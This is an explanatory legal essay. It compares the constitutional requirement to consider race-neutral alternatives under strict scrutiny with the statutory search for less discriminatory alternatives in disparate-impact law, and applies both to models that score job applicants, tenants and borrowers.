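# Narrow tailoring, race-neutral alternatives and the duty to consider a less discriminatory model

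## Background: two legal tests that ask about alternatives

Under two separate tests in United States law, a case can depend on whether someone considered an alternative. The first, from the Constitution, requires a government body that uses race in a decision to be ready to show that it considered workable race-neutral alternatives, meaning policies that pursue the same goal without classifying individuals by race. The second, from statutes on jobs, housing and credit, covers practices that do not mention race but disproportionately harm a protected group. Lawyers call this harm disparate impact, whether or not it was intended. A business can be liable for it if a less discriminatory alternative would have met the same legitimate need.

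Both tests bear on models that score job applicants, tenants or borrowers. Such a model has a developer, who builds it, and a deployer, who uses it to make decisions about people; sometimes one company is both. A developer could usually have built the model differently, which raises the question of whether the constitutional requirement also obliges developers to show, before deployment, that they considered a model with less disparate impact. The question is difficult mainly because the two tests, though both ask about alternatives, apply to different parties and start from opposite kinds of policy.

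### Equal protection and the levels of review

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to "deny to any person within its jurisdiction the equal protection of the laws", and courts hold the federal government to the same obligation through the Fifth. Governments can't treat everyone identically, because almost every law sorts people in some way, such as by age, income or whether they hold a licence. Courts therefore examine the government's reason for sorting people, and they require a better reason for some categories than for others.

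The Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *United States v. Skrmetti*, on Tennessee's ban on certain medical treatments for transgender minors, describes three levels of equal-protection review. Most laws get rational-basis review, under which a court upholds a classification that is rationally related to a legitimate end. The majority applied this test to Tennessee's ban because it read the law as classifying by age and medical use. The Congressional Research Service's *Constitutional Equal Protection Analysis* lists income, disability and veteran status as other classifications that get rational-basis review. Laws that classify by sex get intermediate scrutiny, which requires the state to show an important objective and means substantially related to it. Laws that classify by race, alienage or national origin get strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling government interest and a classification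 narrowly tailored to that interest.

Narrow tailoring, the half of strict scrutiny most relevant here, requires that the government needed to use race and that the use closely fit its purpose. Anderson (2023), in *The Constitution and Race-Conscious Government Action*, a guide for members of Congress, describes the aim as using race no more than necessary. Courts look at several factors, including time limits, waivers, the burden on third parties and whether the government considered race-neutral alternatives.

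According to the Congressional Research Service's *Equal Protection* (2023), strict scrutiny applies whether a racial classification helps a group or harms it, and the government carries the burden of proof on both parts of the test. A racial preference still faces strict scrutiny when it is combined with other factors, as in a grant programme that gives priority to veterans, disabled people and members of a racial minority. Anderson cites one scholar's count in which courts upheld about 30 percent of the statutes they reviewed under strict scrutiny, but the count includes laws on other subjects, such as speech, so it is a poor guide to how a racial preference would fare.

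Strict scrutiny applies when the government distributes benefits or burdens by race. The Congressional Research Service notes that merely collecting racial data rarely raises an equal protection problem. This matters because measuring a model's racial disparate impact requires knowing or estimating the race of the people it scores.

### Whom the Constitution binds

All of this binds only governments. In *Lindke v. Freed* (2024), a resident of Port Huron, Michigan, sued the city manager for violating his right to free speech by deleting his critical comments from the manager's Facebook page and then blocking him. The Supreme Court unanimously agreed that the claim would fail if the manager had run the page as a private citizen, because constitutional rights of this kind protect people against acts of the state. The Court pointed to the same limit in the text of the Fourteenth Amendment, whose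 prohibitions begin "No State shall".

Whether someone acts for the state depends on the source of the power they use, not on who pays them. The Supreme Court recalled a 1964 case about a security guard who enforced a privately owned amusement park's segregation policy against Black protesters. The park employed him, but he acted for the state because the county had deputised him as a sheriff. Conversely, a public official who speaks only for himself does not act for the state.

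A county that uses a scoring model to rank applicants for public benefits counts as the state for this purpose, as local governments generally do. A bank that uses the same model to rank borrowers does not, and the software company that sold the model to both ordinarily does not either, although it could if the county delegated the decision to it.

Federal funding can subject a private organisation to what is in substance the constitutional test. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids race discrimination in programmes that receive federal funds, and Anderson explains that the Supreme Court has treated its reach as the same as that of equal protection. This is why Harvard, a private university, defended its admissions policy under that test. A private deployer with federal funding might be in the same position, and the test's considerable limits would then apply to it along with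 the test's demands.

### Why unequal effects alone do not trigger strict scrutiny

The leading case concerned Test 21, a verbal test that the federal civil service used widely. Recruits had to score at least 40 out of 80 on it to enter the training programme for police officers in the District of Columbia. Black applicants failed at about four times the rate of white applicants. Two rejected applicants challenged the test only on constitutional grounds; Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, did not yet cover federal employees when the suit began. The appeals court applied the Title VII standard anyway. It held that the failure rates were enough to establish a constitutional violation, given the lack of proof that the test measured job performance.

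In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), seven Supreme Court justices held that a law that is neutral on its face and serves a legitimate end does not violate equal protection simply because it burdens one race more than another. Disproportionate impact, "standing alone", does not trigger strict scrutiny. The challenger has to show a discriminatory purpose.

The Court declined to merge the constitutional and statutory tests. Justice White, who wrote the opinion, reasoned that a white applicant who failed Test 21 could hardly claim that the test denied him equal protection, and he did not see how a Black applicant's claim became stronger because other Black applicants had failed too. He also worried that if unequal effects were enough, courts would have to ask for a compelling justification for taxes, welfare rules, licensing requirements and much else that weighs more heavily on the poor, and so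 on the average Black citizen. Any extension of the impact standard, he wrote, "should await legislative prescription." He added that review under Title VII is more probing, and less deferential to administrators, than the Constitution calls for when nobody alleges a discriminatory purpose.

Impact can still be evidence, because a court may infer purpose from all the facts, including very unequal results. In some jury cases, the exclusion of Black citizens was so complete that no innocent explanation was believable. Three years later, in *Personnel Administrator of Mass. v. Feeney*, the Supreme Court considered how far that inference can go. Massachusetts ranked every veteran who passed a civil service exam above every non-veteran, and over 98 percent of the state's veterans were men. In 1973 Ms. Feeney earned the third-highest score on one exam, but the state ranked her behind 12 male veterans,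 11 of whom had scored lower.

The majority conceded that the legislature knew whom the preference would favour, but upheld the law. The Fourteenth Amendment, it wrote, guarantees "equal laws, not equal results." It held that discriminatory purpose means lawmakers chose a course at least partly "because of," not merely "in spite of," its effects on a group. Inevitable harm can support an inference of purpose, but the majority called that inference a "working tool," which other evidence can defeat.

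The distinction between acting "because of" a racial effect and acting "in spite of" it greatly weakens the argument for a constitutional duty to search for less discriminatory models. Suppose a state agency tests a model, sees that it turns down more Black applicants, and deploys it because it predicts well. The agency has acted in spite of the effect, so without other evidence of discriminatory purpose, a court will apply rational-basis review and won't ask which other models the agency tried.

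Justice Marshall, in dissent, came closest to giving alternatives a place in cases about neutral laws. He would have inferred purpose from how severe and foreseeable the impact was and from "the alternatives reasonably available". Where the foreseeable impact was so disproportionate, he would have made the state prove that sex played no part in its choice. Only Justice Brennan joined him. Even on Marshall's view, a neglected alternative is evidence of motive, and a government without a discriminatory motive would have no duty to search for alternatives.

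### Statutes that reach private firms

Employment discrimination law has two main theories, which the National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) traces through five decades of Title VII litigation. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex, and a plaintiff must prove intent. The Supreme Court recognised the second theory, disparate impact, which does not require proof of intent, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. The Court read Title VII to forbid tests that exclude minority applicants unless the employer can tie the tests to job performance. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991.

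These laws do not depend on state action. The U.S. Code's *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* counts corporations, partnerships and labour unions as "persons" and covers employers with fifteen or more employees. In an example from the reference site PolicyRisk, a landlord who rejects a tenant does not violate the Fourteenth Amendment but may violate the Fair Housing Act. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers lenders. In guidance that is now archived, the EEOC (2025), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, treated algorithmic hiring tools like any other selection procedure.

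The reach of disparate impact liability is in dispute. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), the Justice Department unit whose opinions bind federal agencies, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. In a second opinion three days later, the office concluded that the credit statute does not authorize disparate impact claims, according to the lawyers de Kervor and Levine (2026). Neither opinion is a court ruling. Employers can still face disparate impact liability under Title VII, according to the law firm Crowell's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026).

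### The two tests side by side

The constitutional test applies to a policy that uses race, and the court looks for a race-neutral substitute. If a city reserves contracts for minority-owned firms, a judge will ask whether helping small firms of every kind would have achieved the same end. The statutory test applies to a policy that is already neutral, such as a written exam. In the last of three steps in a disparate impact case, the court looks for a less harmful substitute, such as another exam that picks capable workers equally well and excludes fewer Black candidates. A constitutional alternative is therefore a way to stop using race, while a statutory alternative is a way to reduce a racial disparity, and finding one requires looking at results by race. A policy can satisfy either test and fail the other, so a plaintiff may use a statute to challenge the same neutral substitute that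 satisfied the Constitution.

### Model A

In an invented example, a private lender uses a model, Model A, to decide on loan applications. Race is not one of the model's inputs. It approves 4,800 of 8,000 white applicants (60 percent) and 840 of 2,000 Black applicants (42 percent).

Two measures of the difference are common. The selection-rate gap is one group's rate of favourable decisions minus the other's, here 60 − 42 = 18 percentage points. The impact ratio is the protected group's rate divided by the comparison group's, here 42 ÷ 60 = 0.70. Neither measure identifies the cause of the disparity. Incomes or credit histories may differ between the groups, or the model may rely on something that predicts repayment poorly for Black applicants.

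Lawyers and auditors often use the four-fifths rule as a first screen. The rule comes from federal hiring guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). Enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, another name for disparate impact. The white approval rate is 60 percent, so the threshold here is 48 percent. Model A would have to approve 960 Black applicants to reach it, 120 more than it does now, and 1,200 to match the white rate.

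The rule is a rule of thumb, borrowed here from guidelines that cover employment, not lending. By October 2026 the EEOC had sent a proposal to rescind those guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The impact ratio and the gap in approval rates can also lead to different conclusions. A model that approved 95 percent of white applicants and 77 percent of Black applicants would have the same 18-point gap as Model A, but its impact ratio would be 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold. A model that approved 10 percent and 7 percent would have a gap of only 3 points, but its ratio would be 0.70, the same as Model A's.

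## How courts test whether race-neutral alternatives were considered

A government that defends a racial preference must explain why a race-neutral policy would not have been enough. The Supreme Court took about thirty years to work out what that explanation must contain, starting with a footnote in a case about teacher layoffs.

The school board in Jackson, Michigan, had agreed with its teachers' union to lay off the newest teachers first, except that minority teachers could never make up a larger share of the layoffs than of the staff. As a result, the board laid off white teachers while keeping minority teachers with less seniority. In *Wygant v. Jackson Board of Education* (1986), five U.S. Supreme Court justices voted to strike down the arrangement, though they did not all join a single opinion. Justice Powell observed in a footnote that courts had come to use "narrowly tailored" to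 ask also whether the government could have used a lawful, less restrictive means. He quoted a standard for judging such alternatives from the legal scholar Greenawalt, who had written in 1975 that courts should ask whether another approach would serve the interest "about as well and at tolerable administrative expense."

Only two other justices joined that part of Powell's opinion, but later majorities adopted the phrase. Under it, an alternative can defeat a racial preference even if it works slightly less well and costs somewhat more to run. Greenawalt's sentence also covered milder uses of race, and Powell gave an example of one. He thought the board could have adopted hiring goals, which take race into account but spread the burden widely. An applicant who loses out to a hiring goal loses one opportunity among several, while a laid-off teacher loses a job she may have built her life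 around.

Powell placed a lighter burden of proof on the government than later courts would. He required the board to have strong evidence that it had discriminated in the past, but left the teachers with the ultimate burden of proving the plan unconstitutional.

### Whether the decision-maker has to look

The justices soon disagreed about whether a decision-maker must have looked for alternatives or whether it is enough that no good one existed. The Alabama Department of Public Safety had kept all Black troopers out of its upper ranks. A federal court forbade discrimination in promotions in 1972, and in 1979 the department promised to have a fair promotion procedure by 1980. It still had none in 1983, when it urgently needed at least 15 new corporals. The district judge ordered it to promote eight Black and eight white troopers, and to continue one-for-one promotions in each higher rank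 until it had a fair procedure or a quarter of that rank was Black.

In *United States v. Paradise* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order by five votes to four. In the leading opinion, four justices listed "the efficacy of alternative remedies" among the factors in narrow tailoring and then made their own assessment of the alternatives. The department had offered to promote 4 Black and 11 white troopers and had asked for more time. The four justices saw this as another promise from a department that had broken several, and thought it did nothing for troopers who had already missed years of promotions. The federal government, which opposed the order, suggested heavy fines. But nobody had proposed fines to the district judge, and earlier orders to pay the plaintiffs' legal fees had not ended the delays.

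Justice O'Connor dissented. She argued that the judge could have appointed a trustee to write a promotion procedure or held the department in contempt, and that his opinion discussed neither option. The only alternative she found in it was a round of promotions only for Black troopers. She wrote that strict scrutiny required him at least to "expressly evaluate the available alternative remedies."

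This disagreement can decide whether a policy survives. If the only question is whether a workable alternative existed, a court can answer it years later using evidence from lawyers and experts. If the decision-maker also had to consider alternatives, a policy can fail because the record doesn't show that anyone did, even if no neutral measure would have worked. The Court eventually imposed both requirements.

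### Richmond's missing record

Two years after *Paradise*, O'Connor wrote the Court's opinion in a case whose record contained nothing on alternatives. In April 1983 the city council of Richmond, Virginia, required the main contractor on each city construction project to subcontract at least 30 percent of the contract's value to minority-owned businesses, which could come from anywhere in the country. Half of Richmond's population was Black, but minority firms had received 0.67 percent of the city's main construction contracts over the previous five years. Seven people spoke at the council's public hearing, five of them against the plan. One council member asked for a delay so that outside lawyers could check the plan's legality, but the council refused and passed it six to two.

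That autumn the J. A. Croson Company was the only bidder to install toilets and urinals in the city jail. The fixtures made up 75 percent of the contract, so meeting the quota meant buying them from a minority-owned supplier. The one interested supplier had trouble getting credit approval and eventually quoted $6,183.29 more for the fixtures than Croson had included in its $126,530 bid. Croson asked the city to waive the quota or let it raise its price. The city refused both and reopened the bidding, and Croson sued.

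In *City of Richmond v. J. A. Croson Co.* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the plan, mainly because Richmond had not identified any discrimination in its own construction industry that the quota would remedy. The majority found that this made it almost impossible to judge whether the plan was narrowly tailored. It still observed that the 30 percent figure matched no goal except racial balance, and that the city did not seem to have considered "the use of race-neutral means" before setting the quota.

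The majority took its example of a neutral means from the city's own argument. Richmond had explained the shortage of minority contractors partly by their lack of working capital and difficulty obtaining bonds, the guarantees that a contractor will finish the job. If minority firms lack capital more often than others, a city programme that finances small firms, whatever their owners' race, will help them disproportionately. The Court did not estimate how many minority firms such a programme would bring in. It did not need to, because nothing in the record showed that the council had considered any alternative. It contrasted Richmond with Congress, which had adopted a similar preference in 1977 after finding that other remedies had failed.

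*Croson* also held that saving administrative effort cannot justify a rigid racial classification. Richmond already reviewed bids and waiver requests one at a time, so it could have asked whether a particular firm had suffered discrimination, but the quota spared officials that work. Justice Marshall complained in dissent that the Court was imposing an "onerous documentary" obligation on cities to prove local discrimination. The majority replied that the reasons for a racial classification must be "clearly identified and unquestionably legitimate", a standard that also makes other undocumented choices hard to defend.

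Justice O'Connor and three other justices suggested that Richmond could have tried simpler bidding procedures, looser bonding requirements, and training and financial aid for disadvantaged entrepreneurs of all races. Justice Scalia, writing separately, would have allowed a preference for small or new businesses. He would also have allowed one for identified victims of discrimination, because that preference depends on the wrong they suffered rather than their race.

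### What makes an alternative workable

The best-known wording of the requirement comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003). The University of Michigan Law School treated race as a "plus" in an applicant's file. Its opponents argued that neutral policies could have produced a diverse class, and the trial court agreed that the school should have considered using a lottery or putting less weight on grades and test scores. The Supreme Court ruled for the school. O'Connor wrote for five justices that narrow tailoring "does not require exhaustion of every conceivable race-neutral alternative" but does require "serious, good faith consideration of workable race-neutral alternatives", meaning ones that could still give the school a diverse class.

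The majority's reasons for rejecting each proposal show what "workable" means. A lottery would have ended the school's individual review of applicants, and with it every kind of diversity that the school selected for. Lower admissions standards would have made the school "a much different institution". The federal government recommended percentage plans, under which a state university admits every student above a certain rank in each high school, but it did not explain how a law school could use one. An alternative is therefore unworkable if it would force the institution to give up another central aim, even if it would produce the desired racial mix. This standard is generous to the institution, which has considerable say over what its central aims are.

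The majority was also lenient about proof. It explained in some detail why the alternatives would fail but said very little about what the school had studied. It took the school "at its word" that it would prefer a race-neutral formula and would adopt one as soon as practicable. In return, it expected periodic reviews of whether racial preferences were still necessary, and it told universities to learn from states such as California, where state law had already forced public universities to experiment with race-neutral methods.

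In *Parents Involved in Community Schools v. Seattle School Dist. No. 1* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against public school districts in Seattle and in Jefferson County, Kentucky, that used race to decide which children could attend certain schools. A majority found that Seattle had rejected several alternatives, many of them without express racial classifications, "with little or no consideration", and that Jefferson County had presented no evidence that it considered any.

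The majority also took the policies' small effects as evidence that other means would probably have worked. Seattle's racial tiebreaker affected about 307 assignments in the 2000–2001 school year, but the district could identify only 52 students who, because of the tiebreaker, ended up at a school they had not listed. Jefferson County estimated that race determined only 3 percent of its assignments. In *Grutter*, by contrast, the use of race had raised minority representation at the law school from 4 to 14.5 percent.

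Under this reasoning, a small racial preference looks unnecessary, while a large one burdens more people and starts to resemble a quota. The majority recognized this problem and denied that it was recommending greater use of race, but it did not say how large an effect would be enough to show that a preference was necessary.

### Burden, deference and timing in the Texas cases

Abigail Fisher, a white applicant whom the University of Texas rejected in 2008, took her case to the U.S. Supreme Court twice. In the first decision, *Fisher v. University of Texas at Austin* (2013), the Court withdrew much of the trust it had placed in universities in *Grutter*. Courts could still defer in part to a university's judgement that it needed a diverse student body, but not to its judgement that its means were narrowly tailored. The university's consideration of alternatives was "of course necessary" but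 "not sufficient". The reviewing court itself had to be satisfied that no workable race-neutral alternative would produce the educational benefits of diversity. The majority compared approaches by whether a race-neutral one would work "about as well and at tolerable administrative expense", a phrase from Powell's footnote.

A university could now fail the test by not considering alternatives, or by considering them carefully and reaching a conclusion that a judge found wrong. According to University of Virginia School of Law's *Why “Fisher” Means More Work for Colleges*, colleges would therefore have to prove that options such as relying on applicants' socioeconomic status or place of residence would not work.

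Texas met that burden when the case returned. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Fisher v. University of Texas* (2016) confirmed that the university carries "the ultimate burden of demonstrating" that alternatives that are both "available" and "workable" do not suffice. The university's best evidence was its seven years of reviewing applications without considering race, a system that, according to the Court, it had concluded fell short of its goal. Fisher proposed more outreach, more weight on socioeconomic factors, and a larger role for the state's Top Ten Percent Plan, which guaranteed places to students near the top of each Texas high school. The majority found none of these workable. Texas had already tried outreach and socioeconomic factors, and a class chosen on school rank alone would have lacked other kinds of diversity.

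Although the university won, the majority required "constant deliberation and continued reflection" about its admissions policies, so a review that justified a preference one year might not justify it several years later. The government must consider race-neutral alternatives before it adopts a preference and keep considering them for as long as the preference lasts.

The Texas cases also showed that it is unclear what counts as race-neutral. Texas adopted the Top Ten Percent Plan partly to raise minority enrolment, and the plan does so because many of the state's high schools are largely segregated. Justice Ginsburg wrote in 2013 that "only an ostrich" could regard such alternatives as race-unconscious. Anderson notes that the 2016 majority also questioned the plan's neutrality, so courts may treat a policy as race-conscious if officials chose it with its likely racial results in mind. A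 government that searched for and adopted an effective neutral alternative could then be challenged because it had anticipated those results.

### Harvard's committee and the simulations

The litigation against Harvard produced far more evidence on alternatives than any of these cases. Students for Fair Admissions, a membership group that opposes racial preferences, sued in November 2014. Harvard had set up a committee on race-neutral alternatives a few months earlier, but the committee stopped work after the suit began. A new committee under Michael Smith, the dean of Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, started in 2017 and reported in April 2018, about six months before the trial. It concluded that no workable alternative was available at the time and recommended another review in five years.

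At trial, each side's expert used Harvard's admissions data to simulate admitted classes under different rules. David Card, an economist who testified for Harvard, estimated what would happen if Harvard stopped considering race and changed nothing else. Richard Kahlenberg, a policy researcher who testified for the challengers, also changed other preferences. In his leading simulation, Harvard stopped favouring the children of alumni, donors and faculty, and gave a substantial advantage to applicants from disadvantaged backgrounds.

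| Admissions rule | Black share of admitted class | Hispanic share | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard's existing policy | 14% | 14% | 28% |
| No consideration of race, no other change | 6% | 9% | 15% |
| Kahlenberg's leading simulation | 10% | about 19% | about 29% |

Whether Kahlenberg's rule works "about as well" depends on which outcome matters. It would have slightly raised the combined share of Black and Hispanic students, but cut the Black share by more than a quarter. It would also have admitted fewer students with Harvard's highest academic ratings.

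Judge Allison Burroughs, who heard the case without a jury, ruled for Harvard in 2019. She considered the main proposals, including more recruitment, larger preferences for poorer applicants, an end to early admissions and an end to preferences for alumni children. Harvard already recruited widely and offered generous financial aid, and it had dropped early admissions for several years without the hoped-for gain in diversity. In her view, the remaining options, alone or combined, would have reduced Black representation too far or too greatly weakened the academic strength and other qualities Harvard valued. She was applying *Grutter*'s idea of workability to numbers. Harvard won even though the committee's report came late, and an appeals court affirmed the ruling in 2020.

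The Supreme Court reversed in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), which also struck down the University of North Carolina's admissions policy, but the majority did not decide whether Kahlenberg's alternative was workable. Chief Justice Roberts found that the universities' goals, such as training future leaders, were too vague for a court to measure, and that racial categories such as "Asian", which covered both South and East Asians, were too crude to serve those goals. He also found that the policies relied on stereotypes, had no clear end point, and disadvantaged some applicants because of race, since places were limited and favoring one applicant meant disfavoring another. Justice Gorsuch discussed the simulation in a separate opinion and thought it showed that Harvard could nearly reproduce the racial make-up of its class without using race.

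The alternatives requirement therefore survived the decision, but it now matters in fewer cases. If a goal is too vague to measure, a court can't judge whether a neutral policy would achieve it about as well. Outside university admissions, the majority identified only two interests that the Court's precedents had accepted as compelling: remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law, and preventing imminent and serious risks to safety in prisons. A government that can show such an interest still has to meet the standards of *Croson* and *Parents Involved*.

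### Contracting and grants in the lower courts

Public contracting has the longest record of governments trying race-neutral measures first. Anderson describes *H.B. Rowe Co. v. Tippett*, a 2010 decision in which a federal appeals court approved much of North Carolina's preference for minority subcontractors. The state had already waived bonding and licensing requirements for small businesses and had helped disadvantaged firms with bookkeeping, bidding and negotiation. Racial disparities in its contracts persisted, and the challenger could not name a viable neutral alternative that the state had overlooked. Ohio lost a similar case in 2000 because nothing in the historical record showed that its legislature "gave any consideration" to neutral ways of increasing minority participation.

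In 2021 the same appeals court that had ruled against Ohio blocked a federal programme that gave minority-owned restaurants priority for pandemic relief. Congress had wanted to help businesses that earlier aid had missed. The court said Congress could have given priority to restaurants that had received no earlier aid, or to those that could show they had struggled to get capital or credit. Either rule would have identified these restaurants directly instead of using race as a proxy.

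Courts have continued to apply the requirement since the Harvard decision, usually alongside other objections. In *Ultima Services Corp. v. Department of Agriculture*, a federal judge in Tennessee ruled in July 2023 against the Small Business Administration's presumption that members of certain minority groups are socially disadvantaged, which helped them qualify for reserved federal contracts. The judge found, among other defects, that the government had not kept reviewing whether race-neutral alternatives could replace the presumption.

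The government met this requirement in a rare victory in December 2024, when a federal judge in Maryland upheld the Naval Academy's use of race in admissions after a trial. He accepted that a diverse officer corps served national security and found that no workable race-neutral alternative would achieve that diversity. The Academy stopped considering race in 2025, after a change of administration.

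In business programmes, judges have more often focused on the poor fit between the favoured groups and the harm. In March 2024, a federal judge in Texas ruled in *Nuziard v. Minority Business Development Agency* that the agency could not presume disadvantage from an applicant's race, because the list of favoured groups left out many people who might face the same obstacles and included others who might not. In September 2024, a federal judge in Kentucky blocked a similar presumption in *Mid-America Milling Co. v. Department of Transportation*, but only for highway contracts on which the two plaintiff companies bid. The Department of Transportation dropped the presumption nationwide in October 2025. Firms that seek the preference must now show their disadvantage individually, whatever their owners' race, which is close to what the *Croson* majority told Richmond to do in 1989.

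## How disparate impact law tests for a less discriminatory alternative

In a disparate impact case, unlike a constitutional one, the challenger normally has to find a less discriminatory alternative, and the court considers it only after two earlier steps.

### The three steps in Title VII

Congress wrote the steps into Title VII in 1991, in *§ 2000e–2* of the U.S. Code. At the first step, impact, the plaintiff must prove that the employer uses "a particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact". She has to identify the test, interview or rule responsible, not just point to an unbalanced workforce. If the parts of the process are "not capable of separation for analysis", the court may treat the whole process as one practice. That exception could help someone who challenges a machine-learning model, because such models combine many inputs in ways that are hard to separate.

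At the necessity step, the employer must prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If it can't, the plaintiff wins without having to prove that an alternative exists. If it can, the plaintiff may still win at the alternatives step by proving that a suitable alternative exists and that the employer "refuses to adopt such alternative employment practice". The alternative can't be the existing test with a lower pass mark for one race, because the same section of the statute forbids race-based cutoffs and score adjustments.

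Congress did not define a suitable alternative. It told courts to apply the concept "in accordance with the law as it existed on June 4, 1989", the day before the Supreme Court decided *Wards Cove*, which Congress disliked. The meaning of the alternatives step therefore depends on what the Court had held by June 4.

### From Griggs to Wards Cove

The Duke Power Company ran a power station in Draper, North Carolina, where 14 of the 95 employees were Black. Until 1965 it employed Black workers only in its Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other operating departments. When it dropped that policy, it began requiring a high school diploma for transfers out of Labor. New employees seeking jobs outside Labor also had to pass two aptitude tests. In the 1960 census, 34 percent of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, but only 12 percent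 of Black men had.

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the company. Chief Justice Burger wrote that Title VII requires employers to remove "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers" and that an employer must show a "manifest relationship" between a requirement and the job. Duke Power had adopted its requirements "without meaningful study" of whether they predicted performance, and employees without diplomas were doing their jobs well. Burger did not discuss alternative tests, and the company lost because it had no evidence for its requirements rather than because it had failed to compare them with others.

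The alternatives step first appeared in the Supreme Court's 1975 decision in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody*. The Court said that even if an employer proves its tests are job related, the plaintiff may show that other tests would also serve the employer's interest "without a similarly undesirable racial effect". This showing would be evidence that the employer was using its tests as a "pretext" for discrimination. The Court did not need to apply this step because the only issue before it was whether the tests were job related.

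The word "pretext" has complicated the law ever since, because it leaves unclear whether the employer must have known about the alternative. An alternative should count as evidence of a hidden motive only if the employer knew about it, but it can prove that the harm was avoidable whether or not the employer knew.

In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court extended disparate impact claims to promotions that rest on supervisors' judgement. Justice O'Connor, writing for only four justices on this point, worried that employers who could not prove the value of qualities such as loyalty or tact might quietly fill racial quotas to avoid lawsuits. Congress had provided that Title VII does not require preferential treatment to correct an imbalance. To guard against quotas, she wanted high standards of proof, including that courts consider an alternative's "cost or other burdens"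 when deciding whether it would be "equally as effective" as the employer's practice.

Five justices of the Supreme Court adopted this approach a year later in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). Nonwhite workers held most of the cannery jobs at several Alaskan salmon canneries, while white workers held most of the other jobs. The majority ruled that this comparison did not establish disparate impact, since many cannery workers had never sought the other jobs. It also made the employer's defence easier. A practice had to serve the employer's legitimate goals "in a significant way" but did not have to be "essential", and the plaintiff had to persuade the court that the justification failed. Any alternative had to be "equally effective", with cost taken into account. An employer's refusal to adopt such an alternative when the plaintiffs proposed it would undermine its claim to have a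 nondiscriminatory reason.

### What Congress restored in 1991

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 partly reversed *Wards Cove*. One of the Act's stated purposes, which Open Casebook reproduces, was to codify "business necessity" as the Court had explained it in *Griggs* and other decisions before *Wards Cove*. Employers again had to prove business necessity.

Congress dealt with alternatives less clearly. The June 4 date excludes *Wards Cove* but not *Watson*, in which four justices had already mentioned cost and equal effectiveness, so an employer can argue that these conditions were part of the law on that date. A plaintiff can answer that four justices are not a majority and that *Albemarle* still governed, which required only that the alternative "also serve" the employer's interest. Congress also used the word "refuses", which appears in the *Wards Cove* discussion of alternatives but not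 in the *Albemarle* passage.

Later decisions have not resolved how well an alternative must serve the employer's needs. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court majority described an alternative as an available practice that has less disparate impact and serves the employer's legitimate needs, but elsewhere in the opinion it called for an "equally valid" one.

### Housing and credit

Title VII does not govern loan decisions, so the owner of Model A would be subject to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and, if the loans are mortgages, the Fair Housing Act. Congress did not write Title VII's detailed steps into either law, but agencies and courts have supplied them.

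The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) set out a similar three-step test in *Implementation of the Fair Housing Act's Discriminatory Effects Standard* (2013). The defendant must prove that its practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest. The plaintiff can then win by proving that a less discriminatory practice could serve that interest.

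Some commenters wanted HUD to require an "equally effective" alternative. HUD declined, partly because Congress had superseded *Wards Cove* and partly because many housing practices are hard to quantify. The second reason is weaker for a scoring model, because anyone with the right data can count its errors. Other commenters wanted defendants to accept any alternative that did not cause "undue hardship", a standard from disability law, but HUD thought this would burden defendants too heavily. Under the resulting rule, an alternative must serve the lender's real concerns, such as credit risk, and the plaintiff must support it with evidence, but HUD did not specify how much extra expense a lender must bear.

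HUD's 2020 rule would have been much stricter, requiring an equally effective alternative that did not impose materially greater costs or other material burdens on the defendant. The Washington Lawyers' Committee, a civil rights group, had objected in its 2019 *Comments on HUD's Implementation of the Fair Housing Act's Disparate Impact Standard* that the equal-effectiveness requirement contradicted case law. A federal court in Massachusetts blocked the rule before it took effect, and HUD later proposed restoring the 2013 version (HUD, 2021). HUD (2023) restored that version, which set no fixed cost limit. In January 2026, HUD proposed removing the regulation altogether, and in August it still described this as a proposal.

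In 1994, HUD and ten other agencies also warned lenders that a practice justified by business necessity could still be discriminatory if an alternative "could serve the same purpose with less discriminatory effect". The official commentary on the credit regulation, which HUD cited in 2013, required the practice to meet a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably achieve "as well" by means with a less disparate impact. That wording is closer to an equal-effectiveness standard than anything in HUD's 2013 rule.

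### The limits in Inclusive Communities

The Supreme Court first decided whether the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). A Dallas nonprofit argued that Texas had awarded too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black neighbourhoods and too few in white suburbs. The trial court required the state to prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed, and the state lost because it could not. An appeals court reversed because HUD's 2013 rule put the burden on the plaintiff.

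In Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project (2015), five justices agreed that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims, but Justice Kennedy's majority opinion limited them. Under a "robust causality requirement", a statistical disparity is not enough by itself, and the plaintiff must point to a policy of the defendant that caused it. This protects defendants from liability for "racial disparities they did not create". Defendants must also have leeway to explain the valid interests behind their policies. Before a court rejects such a justification, it must find that the plaintiff has shown an available alternative that has less disparate impact and serves the defendant's legitimate needs.

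Kennedy's concern was constitutional. If numbers alone could lead to liability, defendants might adopt quotas to protect themselves, and race might be "used and considered in a pervasive way". The objection applies even when the defendant is a private firm, because a federal statute would have pushed it to classify people by race.

The alternatives step reduces this concern by limiting liability to disparities that a defendant could have avoided while still meeting its needs. A duty to search for alternatives in advance could bring the concern back, since searching means comparing models' results by race.

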